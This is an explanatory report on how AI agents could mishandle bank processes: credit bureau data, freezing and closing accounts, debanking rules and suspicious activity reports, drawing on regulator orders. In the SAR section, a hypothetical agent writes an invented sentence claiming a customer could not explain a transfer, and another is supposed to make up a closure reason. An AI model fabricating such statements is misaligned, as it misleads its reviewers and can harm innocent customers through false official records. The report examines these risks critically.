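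| | TD Bank | American Honda Finance |
|---|---|---|
| Date of order | September 2024 | January 2025 |
| Compensation for customers | $7.76 million | $10.3 million |
| Penalty | $20 million | $2.5 million |
| Scale | Over 22,000 bureau disputes never investigated | Over 300,000 instances of wrong or incomplete data |

TD had to pay each affected customer $150, less than two months of the extra mortgage cost in the example. Neither lender admitted wrongdoing.

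Both orders appear to remain in force. The CFPB's case pages, *TD Bank, N.A* (2024) and *American Honda Finance Corporation* (2025), showed no termination in the summer of 2026, and Honda's order runs until at least January 2030. But by July 2026 the CFPB had cancelled or weakened orders in at least 23 other settled cases, according to *CFPB Enforcement Actions Dismissed or Terminated Under Trump’s CFPB* (2026) by Protect Borrowers, Consumer Federation of America, and Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund. One order was against Carrington, a mortgage company that had misreported borrowers' hardship arrangements, and another was against Toyota's lending arm, partly for false credit reporting. Ending the Toyota order cancelled about $42 million in payments to customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *CFPB Lets Toyota Escape Over $40 Million in Customer Refunds* (2025). Only regulators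 can enforce the basic accuracy duty, so a less active CFPB leaves more of these errors without a remedy.

None of these cases involved an AI agent, and there appears to be no public case yet of one sending false data to a bureau or wrongly confirming disputed data as accurate. The known failures came from ordinary software, outside firms and staff shortages.

### How often credit reports are wrong

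The best-designed study, the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) 2012 study of credit report accuracy, is now old. The FTC had a nationally representative sample of people with credit histories check their reports from all three bureaus. Participants disputed the errors they found, and researchers compared the reports before and after. The sample was 1,001 people and 2,968 reports, according to Claims Journal (2013). One person in five had at least one report changed after a dispute. The National Consumer Law Center (2026), which campaigns for consumers, says about one in 20 had a serious error.

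This method can count an accurate entry as an error, because a bureau also deletes entries that the lender fails to verify. It can also miss real errors if the participant didn't notice them or the lender wrongly verified them. It's hard to say which effect is larger.

Newer figures are higher but much less reliable. In Consumer Reports' *Credit Checkup Improving the Accuracy of Credit Reports* (2024), 44% of those who checked their reports found at least one error, and 27% found one in their debt information. But the participants were volunteers, and people who already suspect a mistake have more reason to volunteer. Money Talks News' *Credit report errors are more common than you might think* adds that only about 3,200 of the 4,300 people asked to take part could get their reports, and that the survey was not nationally representative. Participants also identified the errors themselves,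 so the 27% is a poor basis for estimating how often lenders send credit bureaus wrong data.

According to the National Association of Realtors, the bureaus' trade association has claimed 98% accuracy for credit profiles in reply to an earlier Consumer Reports investigation. Part of the disagreement may be over whether to count wrong entries or people with at least one wrong entry. If 1% of entries were wrong, independently of one another, about 18% of people with 20 entries would have at least one error.

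There is less evidence on what errors cost borrowers. The CFPB said only that Honda's false delinquencies would in some instances lower scores and make credit or housing more expensive or unavailable. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) models the wider effect of unreliable credit data. In that model, the random error in credit scores is about twice as large for minority borrowers as for others, and this difference accounts for roughly half of the estimated gap in access to credit. The larger error comes mainly from the data in people's credit reports, and less from the scoring formula. But some of it arises because reports contain too little information, so the result doesn't give the cost of a single false late mark. The £3,000 used earlier in the review calculation remains a guess.

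Errors may also be getting harder to correct. ProPublica analysed federal complaint data up to February 2026 and found that TransUnion and Experian had sharply reduced the share of complaints they resolved in customers' favour. By October 2025 TransUnion was granting relief about half as often as before. The National Consumer Law Center counted 5 million complaints against the three bureaus in 2025, so some of the fall could reflect weaker complaints. The CFPB's lawsuit accusing Experian of sham investigations was still active in July 2026.

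### Correction in the UK

British bureaus generally keep missed payments and defaults on file for six years. That period comes mostly from industry practice, whereas the American limit of seven years is set by statute. British lenders can report a reduced payment as an "arrangement to pay", which other lenders can see. An AI agent handling a hardship plan in the UK would have to choose whether to report the account as "up to date", "arrangement" or "late", and even the correct choice might count against the customer.

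A borrower can ask the lender or the bureau to correct an entry under data protection law, and normally gets an answer within a month. Under separate consumer credit rules, a bureau has 28 days to say whether it has removed or amended the entry. If it refuses, the borrower can add a statement of up to 200 words to the file, though an automated lender may never read it.

There is no American-style requirement to go through a bureau before suing a lender, and Durkin and Halliday, whose cases appeared earlier, both sued theirs directly. A claim against the bureau can be harder. *Observing and Recommending from a Social Web with Biases* (2016) summarises *Smeaton v Equifax*, in which a bank refused a man a business account and loan because Equifax still showed a bankruptcy order that had ended in May 2002. The Court of Appeal held in 2013 that a bureau must take reasonable steps to keep its data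 accurate but doesn't have to guarantee that it is, which makes it more important that the lender sends accurate data.

### Databases that can block a new account

Banks also share data about current accounts, often after closing one. In the US, ChexSystems and Early Warning Services collect reports of unpaid overdrafts and suspected fraud, and many banks check them before opening an account. In the UK, banks and other firms search a fraud database run by Cifas, a membership organisation. A late-payment record usually makes borrowing more expensive, but an entry in one of these databases can leave someone without an account to receive wages.

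The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers American databases such as ChexSystems, and customers can dispute entries much as they would at a credit bureau. But the Act requires banks to give customers written notice of negative data only when they report it to the main nationwide credit bureaus, so a customer may first learn of a ChexSystems entry when another bank turns them down.

A single reporting fault can affect many people. By January 2022, TD had identified a large number of deposit accounts that it knew or suspected were fraudulent. In April 2023, it found that it was still sending data on hundreds of thousands of them to specialist bureaus, and reporting some as overdrawn. If a thief had opened such an account in another person's name, the overdraft could appear on the victim's record. TD finished correcting the data in August 2023.

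TD's procedures had no instruction to have an entry deleted when staff learned of the fraud outside the formal dispute process. An agent could repeat this failure by correctly marking the account as fraudulent in the bank's system without sending anything to the database, so other banks would still see an overdrawn customer.

The greater danger with Cifas is that an agent files too readily. Cifas expects members to have evidence strong enough to support a report to the police, and a high score from a fraud model doesn't meet that standard by itself. An entry recording misuse of an account can last six years. The customer can ask the filing bank to remove the entry, then ask Cifas to review the case. They can also go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms. Even if the filing bank removes the entry, another bank that closed the customer's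 account because of it doesn't have to reopen the account.

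## Freezing and closing accounts

A bank that suspects something is wrong with an account can block the card, hold a single payment, freeze the whole account, give notice of closure or close the account. If the bank gives an AI agent one tool for setting an account's status, the agent's requests for these steps may differ by only a single word, even though the steps vary widely in how much a mistake harms the customer and how much of that harm the bank can undo.

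### From card block to closure

Practice varies between banks, but the steps usually work like this:

| Step | Usual trigger | Who finds out | What the customer loses | What reversing it restores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card block | An unusual card payment or a lost card | The customer, often by text within minutes | Card purchases and cash withdrawals. Wages and bills still go through | Almost everything except purchases that failed in the meantime |
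| Payment hold | A suspicious transfer or deposit | The customer, and the payee if money fails to arrive | The use of that one sum | The payment, but late |
| Full freeze | A suspected thief in the account, a suspect deposit or a court order | Sometimes nobody outside the bank until a payment fails | All money in the account, and sometimes incoming wages | Access to the balance, but not missed bills or returned wages |
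| Notice of closure | Concerns about crime, a breach of terms or a business decision | The customer, by letter | Nothing yet, but wages and bills must move before the deadline | The account, if the customer hasn't already left |
| Closure | The end of the notice period, or suspected crime | The customer, and sometimes a shared fraud database | The account number, cards, payment instructions and online history | Usually a new account, if the bank agrees to open one |

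Suppose a warehouse worker is due $1,900 in wages on Friday and $1,200 in rent leaves her account the following Monday. On Wednesday she deposits a $900 cheque from the sale of a motorbike, and the bank's agent flags it as a possible forgery. If the agent holds only the cheque, she has to wait for the $900, but she still receives her wages and pays her rent on time.

If the agent freezes the whole account but blocks only outgoing payments, her wages still arrive on Friday, but she can't use them. If the freeze also blocks incoming payments, the wages go back to her employer, whose payroll office may take days to notice and pay her another way. Either way, the rent payment fails on Monday and the landlord adds a late fee.

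On Tuesday the bank confirms that the cheque is good and lifts the freeze. She can use her balance again, but she still has to pay the rent and the fee, and perhaps chase her wages. The bank can refund the fee and write to the landlord, but it can't undo the failed payments.

A closure takes longer to recover from. Her employer and every company that collects a bill from her need new account details. She can no longer download her old statements, though the bank normally keeps its records for years. Landlords and mortgage lenders often ask for several months of statements, which a new bank can't supply. Even if the old bank admits its mistake and offers her another account, that account will probably have a new number and no history.

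### A million frozen customers at Wells Fargo

Two American banks froze accounts on a large scale with automated systems that predate language-model agents. Both settled with regulators in 2022 without admitting or denying the findings.

At Wells Fargo, a fraud detection system flagged accounts with suspect deposits for employees to review. From at least 2011 until October 2016, the bank typically froze all of a customer's accounts there if it believed a deposit was fraudulent. According to the CFPB's order, customers couldn't reach their money for at least two weeks on average, until the bank closed the accounts and returned the balance. The practice affected more than a million customers. Wells Fargo set aside over $160 million to compensate them, and the order required at least $150 where compensation was due.

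The order doesn't give the number of suspect deposits that were genuine, so the million isn't a count of false alarms. The CFPB objected that the bank froze far more money than the suspect deposits. Wells Fargo later switched to holding only the suspect deposit where it could. The order required it to do this, or use another restraint short of a full freeze, whenever that was reasonable and enough to prevent further fraud.

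The CFPB's order describes employee review, so a person apparently had some part in these decisions, although the agency's press release blamed a "faulty automated filter". A reviewer could have judged correctly that a cheque looked forged and still frozen three accounts when a hold on the cheque would have been enough. An AI agent could make the same mistake if the person approving its actions checks only whether the activity is suspicious. The reviewer also has to consider whether a smaller step would be enough.

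The CFPB fined Wells Fargo $1.7 billion in the same order, but the fine also covered car loans, mortgages and overdraft fees. The order is no longer in force, as Wells Fargo (2025) announced that January.

### Bank of America and the unemployment cards

During the pandemic, Bank of America issued prepaid cards that carried unemployment benefits for 12 states. When a cardholder reported a payment they hadn't made, the bank had to investigate. Until September 2020, staff might compare the payment's location with the cardholder's home, look at ATM footage or contact the cardholder.

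Claims surged that summer. From 28 September the bank screened them with a new automated filter that checked for three indicators. If a claim met any one of them, the bank decided that no error had occurred and, for most of the period, also froze the account. Someone who reported a theft could therefore lose both the stolen money and access to the rest of their money.

The bank relied on the filter until 8 June 2021. By then the bank had wrongly rejected about 188,000 claims without further investigation, according to the CFPB, and the filter had flagged claims from more than 100,000 people. Customers went weeks, and sometimes months, without their benefits. The bank also refused new benefit payments into frozen accounts, much as wages were returned in the example above. Some customers missed phone and utility bills, and some faced eviction, foreclosure or the repossession of a car.

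Getting an account back was especially hard in California. The bank generally sent customers to the state's Employment Development Department to prove their identity again. The only exceptions were people whose hardship complaints reached the bank's executives through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the press. In August 2020, the department was answering and resolving only 1% of its calls. The bank met with department officials dozens of times that summer but didn't tell them the filter was coming.

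In March 2021 the bank replaced these freezes with what it called blocks. A block also stopped every transaction, but customers could regain the use of their card by proving their identity directly to the bank. How easily a bank can reverse a freeze therefore depends on whether it has enough people to lift it, as well as on its software. A bank that lets an agent freeze accounts faster than staff can release them will have the same problem.

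The bank also made two batch changes that an agent could easily repeat. For about two months, a fault stopped the freezes from taking effect. After discovering this, the bank froze most of the affected accounts around 17 December, in some cases more than ten weeks after flagging them. It also ran the filter over old Californian claims that it had already investigated and paid, then took back the credits on more than 11,000 of them, which the CFPB called abusive.

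An internal presentation in September 2020 described detailed reviews of individual accounts as "unmanageable" at that volume. An AI agent might now manage some of that work, since it could read the claim, compare locations and message the cardholder. Such an agent is better compared with the three-indicator filter the bank actually chose than with a careful investigator who has plenty of time. But if the agent treated the filter's flag as proof of fraud, it would only add a more convincing explanation to the filter's result.

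The order forbids Bank of America from freezing these cards solely because of an automated fraud filter. It's unclear whether a further check by an AI agent would satisfy that wording, and there appears to be no ruling on this.

The bank paid the CFPB a $100 million penalty, and the OCC (2022) fined it another $125 million. It also had to compensate customers for rejected claims, pay a lump sum for the consequences of losing access, and offer an individual review to anyone with larger losses. The OCC ended its order in June 2026 (Hill, 2026, *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses*). The CFPB's separate order is due to run until at least July 2027, and its case page, *Bank of America, N.A*, showed no termination as of June 2026.

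### How often a good filter is wrong

Neither order gives an error rate, but a worked example shows why even an accurate filter can freeze mostly innocent customers. Suppose a bank has 1,000,000 accounts and 0.1% of them, or 1,000, are fraudulent. Its filter detects 90% of those and raises a false alarm on 0.5% of the rest:

- Correct freezes: 0.9 × 1,000 = 900
- Wrong freezes: 0.005 × 999,000 = 4,995
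- Share correct: 900 ÷ 5,895 ≈ 15%

The filter wrongly freezes the accounts of only 0.5% of innocent customers, but because there are far more innocent customers than fraudsters, those wrongly frozen still outnumber the fraudsters it catches by more than five to one. Some of the 900 correct freezes also lock out a genuine owner whose account a thief has taken over.

Changing one input at a time shows what matters:

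| Change | Correct freezes | Wrong freezes | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 4,995 | 15% |
| Detection rises to 100% | 1,000 | 4,995 | 17% |
| False alarms fall to 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| Fraud rises to 1% of accounts | 9,000 | 4,950 | 65% |

Reducing false alarms would greatly increase the share of flagged accounts that are actually fraudulent, as would using the agent only where fraud is common. Catching every fraudster would barely change it. When a bank tests an agent on high-risk accounts, two in three of the accounts it flags may be fraudulent, but across all customers that may fall to about one in seven for the same agent because fraud is rarer.

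These inputs are invented, and there appear to be no published measurements of banks' false-alarm rates to replace them. Banks accept that false alarms happen. Trew (2024), writing for the American Bankers Association in *Closing the book on account closures*, says some of the warning signs authorities give banks are vague or may catch innocent activity.

### Why a freeze and a closure need different rules

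If 85% of freezes are wrong, requiring a person's approval before each one could prevent many mistakes, but thieves can keep taking money while alerts await review. If checking an alert takes ten minutes, 5,895 alerts would take about 980 hours, or a week's work for 25 people.

Suppose each of the 900 fraudulent accounts would lose $2,000 while its alert waited in the queue. Freezing first would then prevent $1.8 million of theft, or about $360 for each of the 4,995 wrong freezes. A freeze that lasts an afternoon costs most people much less than that, so freezing first is the better policy if freezes are that short. A two-week freeze that includes a payday and a rent payment could easily cost more than $360, in which case the policy does more harm than good.

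A thief usually tries to empty an account quickly, so most of the benefit of a freeze comes in its first hours. The harm to an innocent customer starts small and grows as bills fall due. The bank can therefore freeze the account first and review the case soon afterwards, perhaps with a time limit that lifts the freeze if nobody has reviewed the case.

Hsu and colleagues give a similar example of an agent acting without prior approval. A card-fraud system approves or declines each payment within milliseconds, can act only within preset rules, and notifies a person afterwards. The people responsible do their work beforehand by writing the rules.

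GOLDAi's *Response to Consultation*, a submission by the vendor's founder to the Financial Stability Board (an international body of regulators), also favours human control of the rules. It cites a bank where an agent proposes new fraud-detection rules and the fraud team approves each one before use. The founder has a pending patent on a related design and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the approach suits freezes because people make their decision before a rule is used, when they have time to consider it.

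That approach has limits, since Bank of America's filter was itself a rule that the bank had adopted. Before approving such a rule, a bank should estimate how many innocent customers' accounts it will freeze and check that staff can unfreeze them in time. In the example, the bank would need to prepare for about 5,000 wrong freezes. If staff could clear only 200 alerts a day, the last customers in the queue would wait about a month.

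Closing an account is rarely as urgent as freezing it. Once the freeze has stopped the thief, waiting another week to close the account adds little to the bank's losses. Closing every flagged account would wrongly remove 4,995 customers. Suppose reviewers checked each account first and correctly judged 95% of the fraudulent ones and 95% of the innocent ones. The bank would then close 855 fraudulent accounts and about 250 innocent ones, so almost a quarter of closures would still be wrong. The bank therefore has good reason to hear from the customer before deciding. This calculation assumes that the reviewers don't simply repeat the filter's mistakes.

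Slowing down closures could hurt customers if their accounts stay frozen in the meantime. Wells Fargo's customers got their money back only when the bank closed their accounts, so a longer review would have prolonged the lockout. While a bank decides whether to close an account, it should use the smallest restriction that will stop the suspected fraud, or give the customer another way to receive wages and pay rent.

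### The dispute over debanking

Banks close many accounts that involve no stolen card or forged cheque. Bryan Delaney, who owns a bar in New York, regularly deposited his takings in cash. In 2023 his bank closed his accounts and deactivated his credit cards. According to Reason's *How To Recover From Debanking*, the bank objected to his frequent deposits of less than $10,000, the amount above which banks must report cash transactions. Splitting deposits to avoid such a report is a crime called structuring. Delaney's deposits were below the limit because that was what the bar earned.

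The article is by an employee of the Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns for financial privacy. He believes that the law makes banks spy on their customers, and that too many suspicious activity reports on one account can lead to its closure. Trew replies that a bank's duty to file reports isn't itself the basis for ending a customer relationship. These views can be reconciled, because the same deposits could lead a bank both to file a report and to decide that the customer isn't worth the risk.

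Banks argue that they have to work with poor information. US law requires them to look for money laundering, terrorist financing and fraud, but they lack the investigative powers of the police. Trew says banks usually question the customer first and consider closing the account only if they are still concerned. She also says that no closure decision comes from "an algorithm without human review", but gives no figures to support this. A bank that let an AI agent close accounts by itself could no longer make that claim.

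Another complaint is that banks drop whole groups of customers because assessing each one costs too much, a practice regulators call de-risking. In 2023 the US Treasury warned that it harms financial inclusion, and broad de-risking can also push money outside the regulated system, as Mondaq's *Navigating The US Policy Landscape On De-Risking And Debanking* explains. An AI agent could make individual assessments cheaper, which would weaken the excuse for dropping everyone in a category. It could also make de-risking worse if it learned to treat "money-transfer business" as enough reason to drop a customer.

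The most political complaint is that banks reject people for their opinions or for running lawful but unpopular businesses. The best-known British case is that of Nigel Farage, the leader of Reform UK, who threatened legal action after Coutts, a private bank in the NatWest group, closed his account in 2023.

In the US, the OCC reviewed nearly 100,000 complaints and hundreds of individual decisions at the nine largest national banks. Its October 2026 report found that the banks had policies on "reputation risk", the danger that a customer might bring bad publicity, but no clear standards for measuring it. According to National Law Review's *OCC Final Report on Debanking Focuses on Subjective Risk Practices*, the policies restricted industries such as coal, firearms, tobacco and digital assets. Some banks also scored customers on reputation or used decision tables for negative news. Banks made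 exceptions to keep lucrative customers, so smaller businesses may have suffered most.

The OCC carried out this review because the president had ordered regulators to look for politicised debanking. It didn't rule that any bank had broken the law, and it acknowledged that Congress, shareholders, activists and state officials had put pressure on the banks. Still, a bank that asked an agent to search the news about each customer and rate the "reputational concern" would be automating a practice that the OCC criticised for its vague standards. The agent could produce a precise-looking score for something the bank had never defined.

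Account closures have become much more common in Britain, but it is less clear how many are unfair. Banks closed an estimated 408,000 accounts in 2023–24, about nine times as many as in 2016–17, according to Which?'s *New rules to stop banks from unfairly closing your account*. In the same year, the Financial Ombudsman Service received 3,858 complaints about debanking and upheld 36% of those it decided, which is a high error rate. But 36% is a poor estimate for closures in general, because there was less than one complaint for every hundred closures and people with strong cases are probably more likely to complain.

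### New rules in the US and the UK

President Trump signed the executive order *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans* on 7 August 2025. It defines "politicized or unlawful debanking" as restricting someone's access to financial services because of their political or religious beliefs, or because of lawful business activities that the bank disfavours for political reasons. Mondaq's *Federal And State Efforts Intensify Focus On 'Debanking'* says that decisions to offer services under the order should rest on "individualized, objective, and risk-based analyses". The order told regulators to stop using reputation risk and to investigate banks' past practices.

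Agencies began applying it within weeks. The Small Business Administration, which backs loans to small firms, told more than 5,000 lenders to find any such policies and repair the harm those policies had caused, according to Mondaq's *Debanking Developments*. The OCC now considers a bank's record on debanking, where relevant, when the bank applies for regulatory approvals.

The OCC and the FDIC then issued a joint rule, effective 9 June 2026, that forbids both agencies to criticise a bank over reputation risk. They also may not press a bank to close an account because of the customer's political or religious views, or solely because the customer runs a lawful but politically disfavoured business. The agencies argue in the Federal Register (2026) that supervisors had little ability to predict which customers would cause damaging publicity. The OCC also found that its reputation risk ratings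 didn't help forecast bank failures once it accounted for its main ratings of a bank's condition.

The rule binds regulators, but banks can still make their own decisions, subject to other laws. Florida, Tennessee and Idaho have stricter "fair access" laws that limit the grounds on which banks can refuse or drop customers, so an agent may need different rules for different states.

The OCC is considering a rule against political and religious discrimination by banks, as well as guidance on how to apply anti-money-laundering law to certain customers, according to Legal 500's *OCC Releases Report On Large Bank “Debanking Activities”* (2026). On the day the OCC published its October report, the CFPB said it would investigate the banks named there, and others, under existing consumer laws. The CFPB's announcement creates no new duties, according to Legal 500's *CFPB Announces New Initiative Targeting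 Debanking Practices At Large Financial Institutions* (2026). None of these measures gives customers a general right to advance notice or to reasons, so customers still depend largely on the account agreement for both.

The UK has instead changed the rules for ordinary closures, whatever the customer's politics. Banks previously had to give two months' notice but didn't have to give a reason. For contracts agreed from 28 April 2026, they must give 90 days' notice and a clear written explanation. Before the change took effect, Which? reported that banks could choose whether to extend the new terms to older contracts, so many existing customers may still have the weaker protection. The minimum notice also doesn't apply when a bank thinks someone is using the account for crime.

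An agent that closes British accounts needs the date of the contract and the reason for the closure. The reason matters more, because labelling a case "suspected fraud" can turn a 90-day process into an immediate closure. If a bank lets an agent choose that label without review, it in effect lets the agent decide whether the customer gets any notice.

### When the bank can't give its reasons

Banks must keep suspicious activity reports secret, and Britain has similar limits on "tipping off". These rules also affect closures that involve no report. If a bank explained every closure except those linked to a report, customers could infer from its silence that a report existed. The bank's safest course is to send the same vague letter to every customer whose account it closes, perhaps saying that it has "completed a review of your account".

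That makes an appeal much weaker. Delaney could have answered a question about the size of his deposits by showing the bar's daily sales. A customer who receives only the standard letter doesn't know which transactions to explain, and can say little except that they have done nothing wrong. The employee who hears the appeal may see the real reason in the file but be unable to discuss it, so a mistake the customer could have quickly cleared up stays in the bank's records.

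A bank can reduce the problem by asking customers questions before it decides, such as where a deposit came from. It can do this without revealing whether it has filed a report, and an agent could ask at little expense to the bank. The bank can also usually tell customers that it has frozen their account and what documents they should send. According to the CFPB, Bank of America's letters to customers in California told them about suspicious or fraudulent activity but didn't mention that the bank had frozen their accounts, so its failures there had little to do with secrecy.

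Agents that write to customers about closures add two further risks. An agent that can read the whole case file might disclose a confidential report when a customer presses it for an explanation. An agent that can't read the file might invent a plausible reason, such as inactivity, and the customer would then waste time contesting it. The bank can avoid both risks by limiting the agent to a short list of approved reasons. Appeals should go to a person who can read the confidential file, took no part in the original decision and has the authority to reopen the account.

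## Filing reports with the authorities

Banks keep closure letters vague largely to keep suspicious activity reports (SARs) confidential. In the United States, banks send SARs to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury unit that stores them for investigators to search. An AI agent can do most of the work leading up to a SAR, and could also file the report if it had the right credentials.

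Suppose a woman who owns three food stalls deposits $9,400 in cash on a Friday and $8,900 the next Monday. Two days later she receives $14,000 from abroad. Her bank's monitoring software raises an alert, and an AI agent opens the case.

### From alert to filed report

| Stage | What happens | What a mistake leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Software flags unusual transactions | Nothing outside the bank, though suspect money can move in the meantime |
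| Investigation | An analyst or agent gathers records and looks for an innocent explanation | A gap that someone can still fill |
| Decision | The bank decides to report or closes the alert | Possibly a missed deadline, if it wrongly closes the alert |
| Narrative | Someone writes up who did what, when, and why it looks suspicious | A draft that a reviewer can still correct |
| Filing | The bank submits the form and narrative to FinCEN | A report that investigators may already have read |
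| Retention | The bank keeps the report and its supporting documents for five years | Missing evidence, if the bank loses the documents |

The federal regulation *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* (eCFR) requires a bank to report transactions totaling at least $5,000 that it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect are connected with crime or designed to evade reporting rules. It also covers a transaction that has no apparent lawful purpose or is unusual for that customer, if the bank has examined the available facts and knows of no reasonable explanation. Banks can report smaller transactions voluntarily. The $5,000 threshold measures the size of the customer's transaction, so it doesn't indicate how much harm a false report could do.

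The stall owner's cash deposits look odd because they fall below the $10,000 limit for reporting cash, like those of Delaney, the bar owner. But FinCEN and the bank regulators say in *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) that deposits near that limit aren't enough by themselves to require a SAR. The bank also needs some reason to suspect that she chose the amounts to avoid a report, since they might simply match her takings.

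The last item to explain is the $14,000 transfer. Her brother sold their late parents' flat and sent her half of the first instalment. The agent could have learned this by sending her one message. Instead, it drafts a narrative that says "The customer was unable to explain the source of the transfer," although nobody had asked her. The reviewer expects to find a sentence like this in a SAR and approves it.

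### When the 30 days begin

A bank has 30 calendar days to file a suspicious activity report (SAR) after it first detects facts that may justify one. If it hasn't identified a suspect, it can take another 30 days to do so, but it must file within 60 days of that first detection. When a crime needs immediate attention, such as continuing money laundering, the bank must also telephone law enforcement straight away. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) gives the SAR deadline as an example of a rule that predates AI agents but still applies to what they do.

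US examiners have long accepted that the 30 days begin when the bank's review gives it reason to suspect something, not necessarily when an alert appears, so staff have some time to look into it. An agent could shorten that time. Suppose it reads the stall owner's alert on 3 March and writes "probable structuring" in the case notes, but no analyst opens the case until 20 April. An examiner could argue that the bank had reason to suspect her on 3 March, so the report was due on 2 April. The bank could reply that software doesn't suspect anything and that detection began when a person read the note. The rule refers to detection "by the bank" without specifying whether an agent's finding counts. A bank can avoid the argument by having somebody read the agent's findings within days.

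An agent that learned its procedure from old manuals could also keep producing follow-up reports under an outdated practice. In 2000 FinCEN suggested that banks report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days, and many came to treat this as a duty to review the customer again after every SAR. Under the October 2025 answers, no such separate review is required. Banks that still choose the 90-day cycle can file the first report on day 30 and the next by day 150, covering activity through day 120. If the agent also treated the first SAR as evidence for the second, one invented sentence could support a series of reports, and repeated reports may lead a bank to close the account.

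### What a false report can do

Most suspicious activity reports probably have no effect that the customer would notice, but a few lead to a criminal investigation. The bank's legal protection covers even reports that turn out to be wrong.

A Puerto Rican bank's report on a customer named Stoutt was the basis for a federal indictment, according to the law firm Burns White (2016). The court dismissed the charges, and Stoutt sued the bank. According to the appeal judgment published by FindLaw, the trial court held that the bank had absolute immunity. The appeal court agreed that the bank was immune.

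The immunity dates from 1992. FinCEN's *Federal Court Reaffirms Protections for Financial Institutions* explains that Congress wanted to protect banks and their employees from civil claims over such reports. In *Gregory v. Bank One*, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Indiana (2002) cited earlier decisions that protect a report even if no crime took place and even if the bank didn't investigate in good faith. Federal circuits disagree about whether the bank must at least have believed in good faith that a crime was possible, according to Money Laundering News' *Just How Safe Is the SAR Safe Harbor Provision* (2018). The appeal court in Stoutt's case required no such belief, but an earlier decision, *Lopez*, did.

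That disagreement matters more if an agent writes the report. Where a court requires good faith, a bank would have to show that someone held the suspicion. If the log shows that an officer approved the narrative four seconds after it appeared, it would be poor evidence that the officer held it.

Unlike a borrower with a wrong late mark, the stall owner can't dispute the report, because she doesn't know it exists. If the agent has made a mistake, the bank won't hear about it from her and has to find it some other way.

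### Correcting a report

Suppose an analyst later phones the stall owner about something else, learns about the flat and realises that the narrative is false. FinCEN tells banks to correct a SAR by ticking a box marked "Correct/amend prior report", entering the earlier report's identification number and completing the whole form again. The narrative must begin by noting the corrections. The new version gets its own number, according to a training copy of FinCEN's instructions. *How to File an Amended SAR*, a help page from the software vendor Green Check Verified, states that the original remains on record unchanged.

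The amendment therefore compensates for the first report but doesn't erase it, so an investigator who searches the database afterwards should find both versions, with the correction marked. But an investigator who read the first version in April may already have opened a file on the stall owner, asked another bank for her records or passed her name to a colleague. The bank generally can't tell who has read the report, so it can't contact every reader the way it might contact a mortgage lender about a wrong late mark.

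Banks can't rely on the filing system to catch this kind of mistake. FinCEN (2009) separates primary errors, such as a blank narrative or a missing employer number, from secondary ones, such as an invalid telephone number. Banks must refile after a primary error but only have to avoid repeating a secondary one. Software can detect most of these examples. An invented sentence in a complete, well-formatted narrative would pass such checks, though it could do far more harm than a wrong postcode.

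### Closing an alert by mistake

Wrongly closing an alert is even harder to notice than wrongly filing a report. Suppose the transfers were the proceeds of fraud, and the agent had closed the alert because the amounts seemed ordinary for a food business. The bank can reopen the alert at any time, but by then the money may have left the country, a shop may have recorded over its camera footage, and the bank's filing deadline may have passed. A late report still gives investigators the information, though perhaps too late to trace the money.

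US law does not require the bank to write down why it closed the alert. FinCEN and the regulators confirmed this in their October 2025 answers, and added that a short statement is usually enough if a bank chooses to keep one. Skipping the explanation is sensible when an analyst would have to write each one by hand, but an agent can save its reasons and the records it consulted with almost no effort. Without them, nobody could later work out which other alerts the agent had closed for the same bad reason.

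A small random sample of closed alerts can easily miss the ones that should have been reported. Suppose a bank gets 10,000 alerts a month, 300 of which should be reported, and its agent closes 8,000, including 15 of those 300. A reviewer who checks 100 closed alerts at random has about a 17% chance of finding any of the 15. For a 95% chance, the reviewer would have to check about 1,450. The bank would do better to check closed alerts that resemble past reports, or to mix old cases with known answers into the agent's queue and see whether it closes the ones that should be reported.

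### What a bank may tell the customer

The rule forbids a bank to disclose a SAR "or any information that would reveal the existence of a SAR". In September 2026 US regulators told banks that they can say more than they do in the standard vague letter. According to FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), the secrecy doesn't cover the underlying facts, such as the dates, amounts and parties to a transaction. A bank can ask where money came from and can say that it restricted or closed an account because of suspected fraud. Discussing those facts doesn't break the rule, even if a well-informed customer could guess from them that the bank had filed a report.

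The statement changes no law and doesn't oblige banks to explain themselves, so some will probably keep sending the same vague letters. But the law firm Morrison Foerster concludes in *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) that regulators want banks to be more forthcoming. This means the bank had no legal reason to avoid asking the stall owner about the $14,000 before it filed.

An agent can still give a report away in less obvious ways:

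- A customer asks whether the bank has reported her. If the agent answers "no" to everyone it hasn't reported and "I can't discuss that" to everyone else, the second answer reveals the report. *Provable Authority* therefore extends the secrecy to a report's non-existence.
- A lawyer in a civil case demands the customer's records, and an agent gathers everything in the file, including the SAR. The bank must refuse to produce the report and tell FinCEN about the request.
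- The agent gives a draft a helpful file name that includes the customer's name. FinCEN strongly recommends against this, since file names can turn up in places where the report itself doesn't.

*Provable Authority* (2026), a proposal for exchanging permissions between organisations and their agents, suggests passing on only an instruction such as "Hold: manual review required" and keeping the reason in a restricted file. This would also work between a bank's own agents. The agent that answers customers needs access to the hold status of a payment, but not to the SAR. As with closure letters, the wording of the instruction should be the same whether or not there is a report.

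### Why banks file too much

A bank may pay a large fine for failing to report a crime, but it usually pays nothing for reporting an innocent customer, because the customer doesn't know about the report and the law protects the bank. This encourages defensive filing, in which a bank reports a doubtful case mainly to protect itself.

In a model by the economist Előd Takáts (*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, 2011), higher fines at first make banks report more crime, but beyond some point banks report nearly everything. Investigators then can't tell which reports the banks were worried about. Takáts suggested lower fines and a fee for each report.

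Some evidence suggests that real reports have this problem. US financial institutions filed about 4.6 million SARs in the 2023 fiscal year. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks and wants lighter rules, surveyed 19 banks in 2018. Among those that kept track, the median bank heard back from law enforcement on only 4% of its reports. Investigators can use a report without contacting the bank, so the true share of useful reports is probably higher. The US Treasury shares the concern, and an official announcing the October 2025 answers said that SARs shouldn't work by "overwhelming the system with noise" (FinCEN, 2025).

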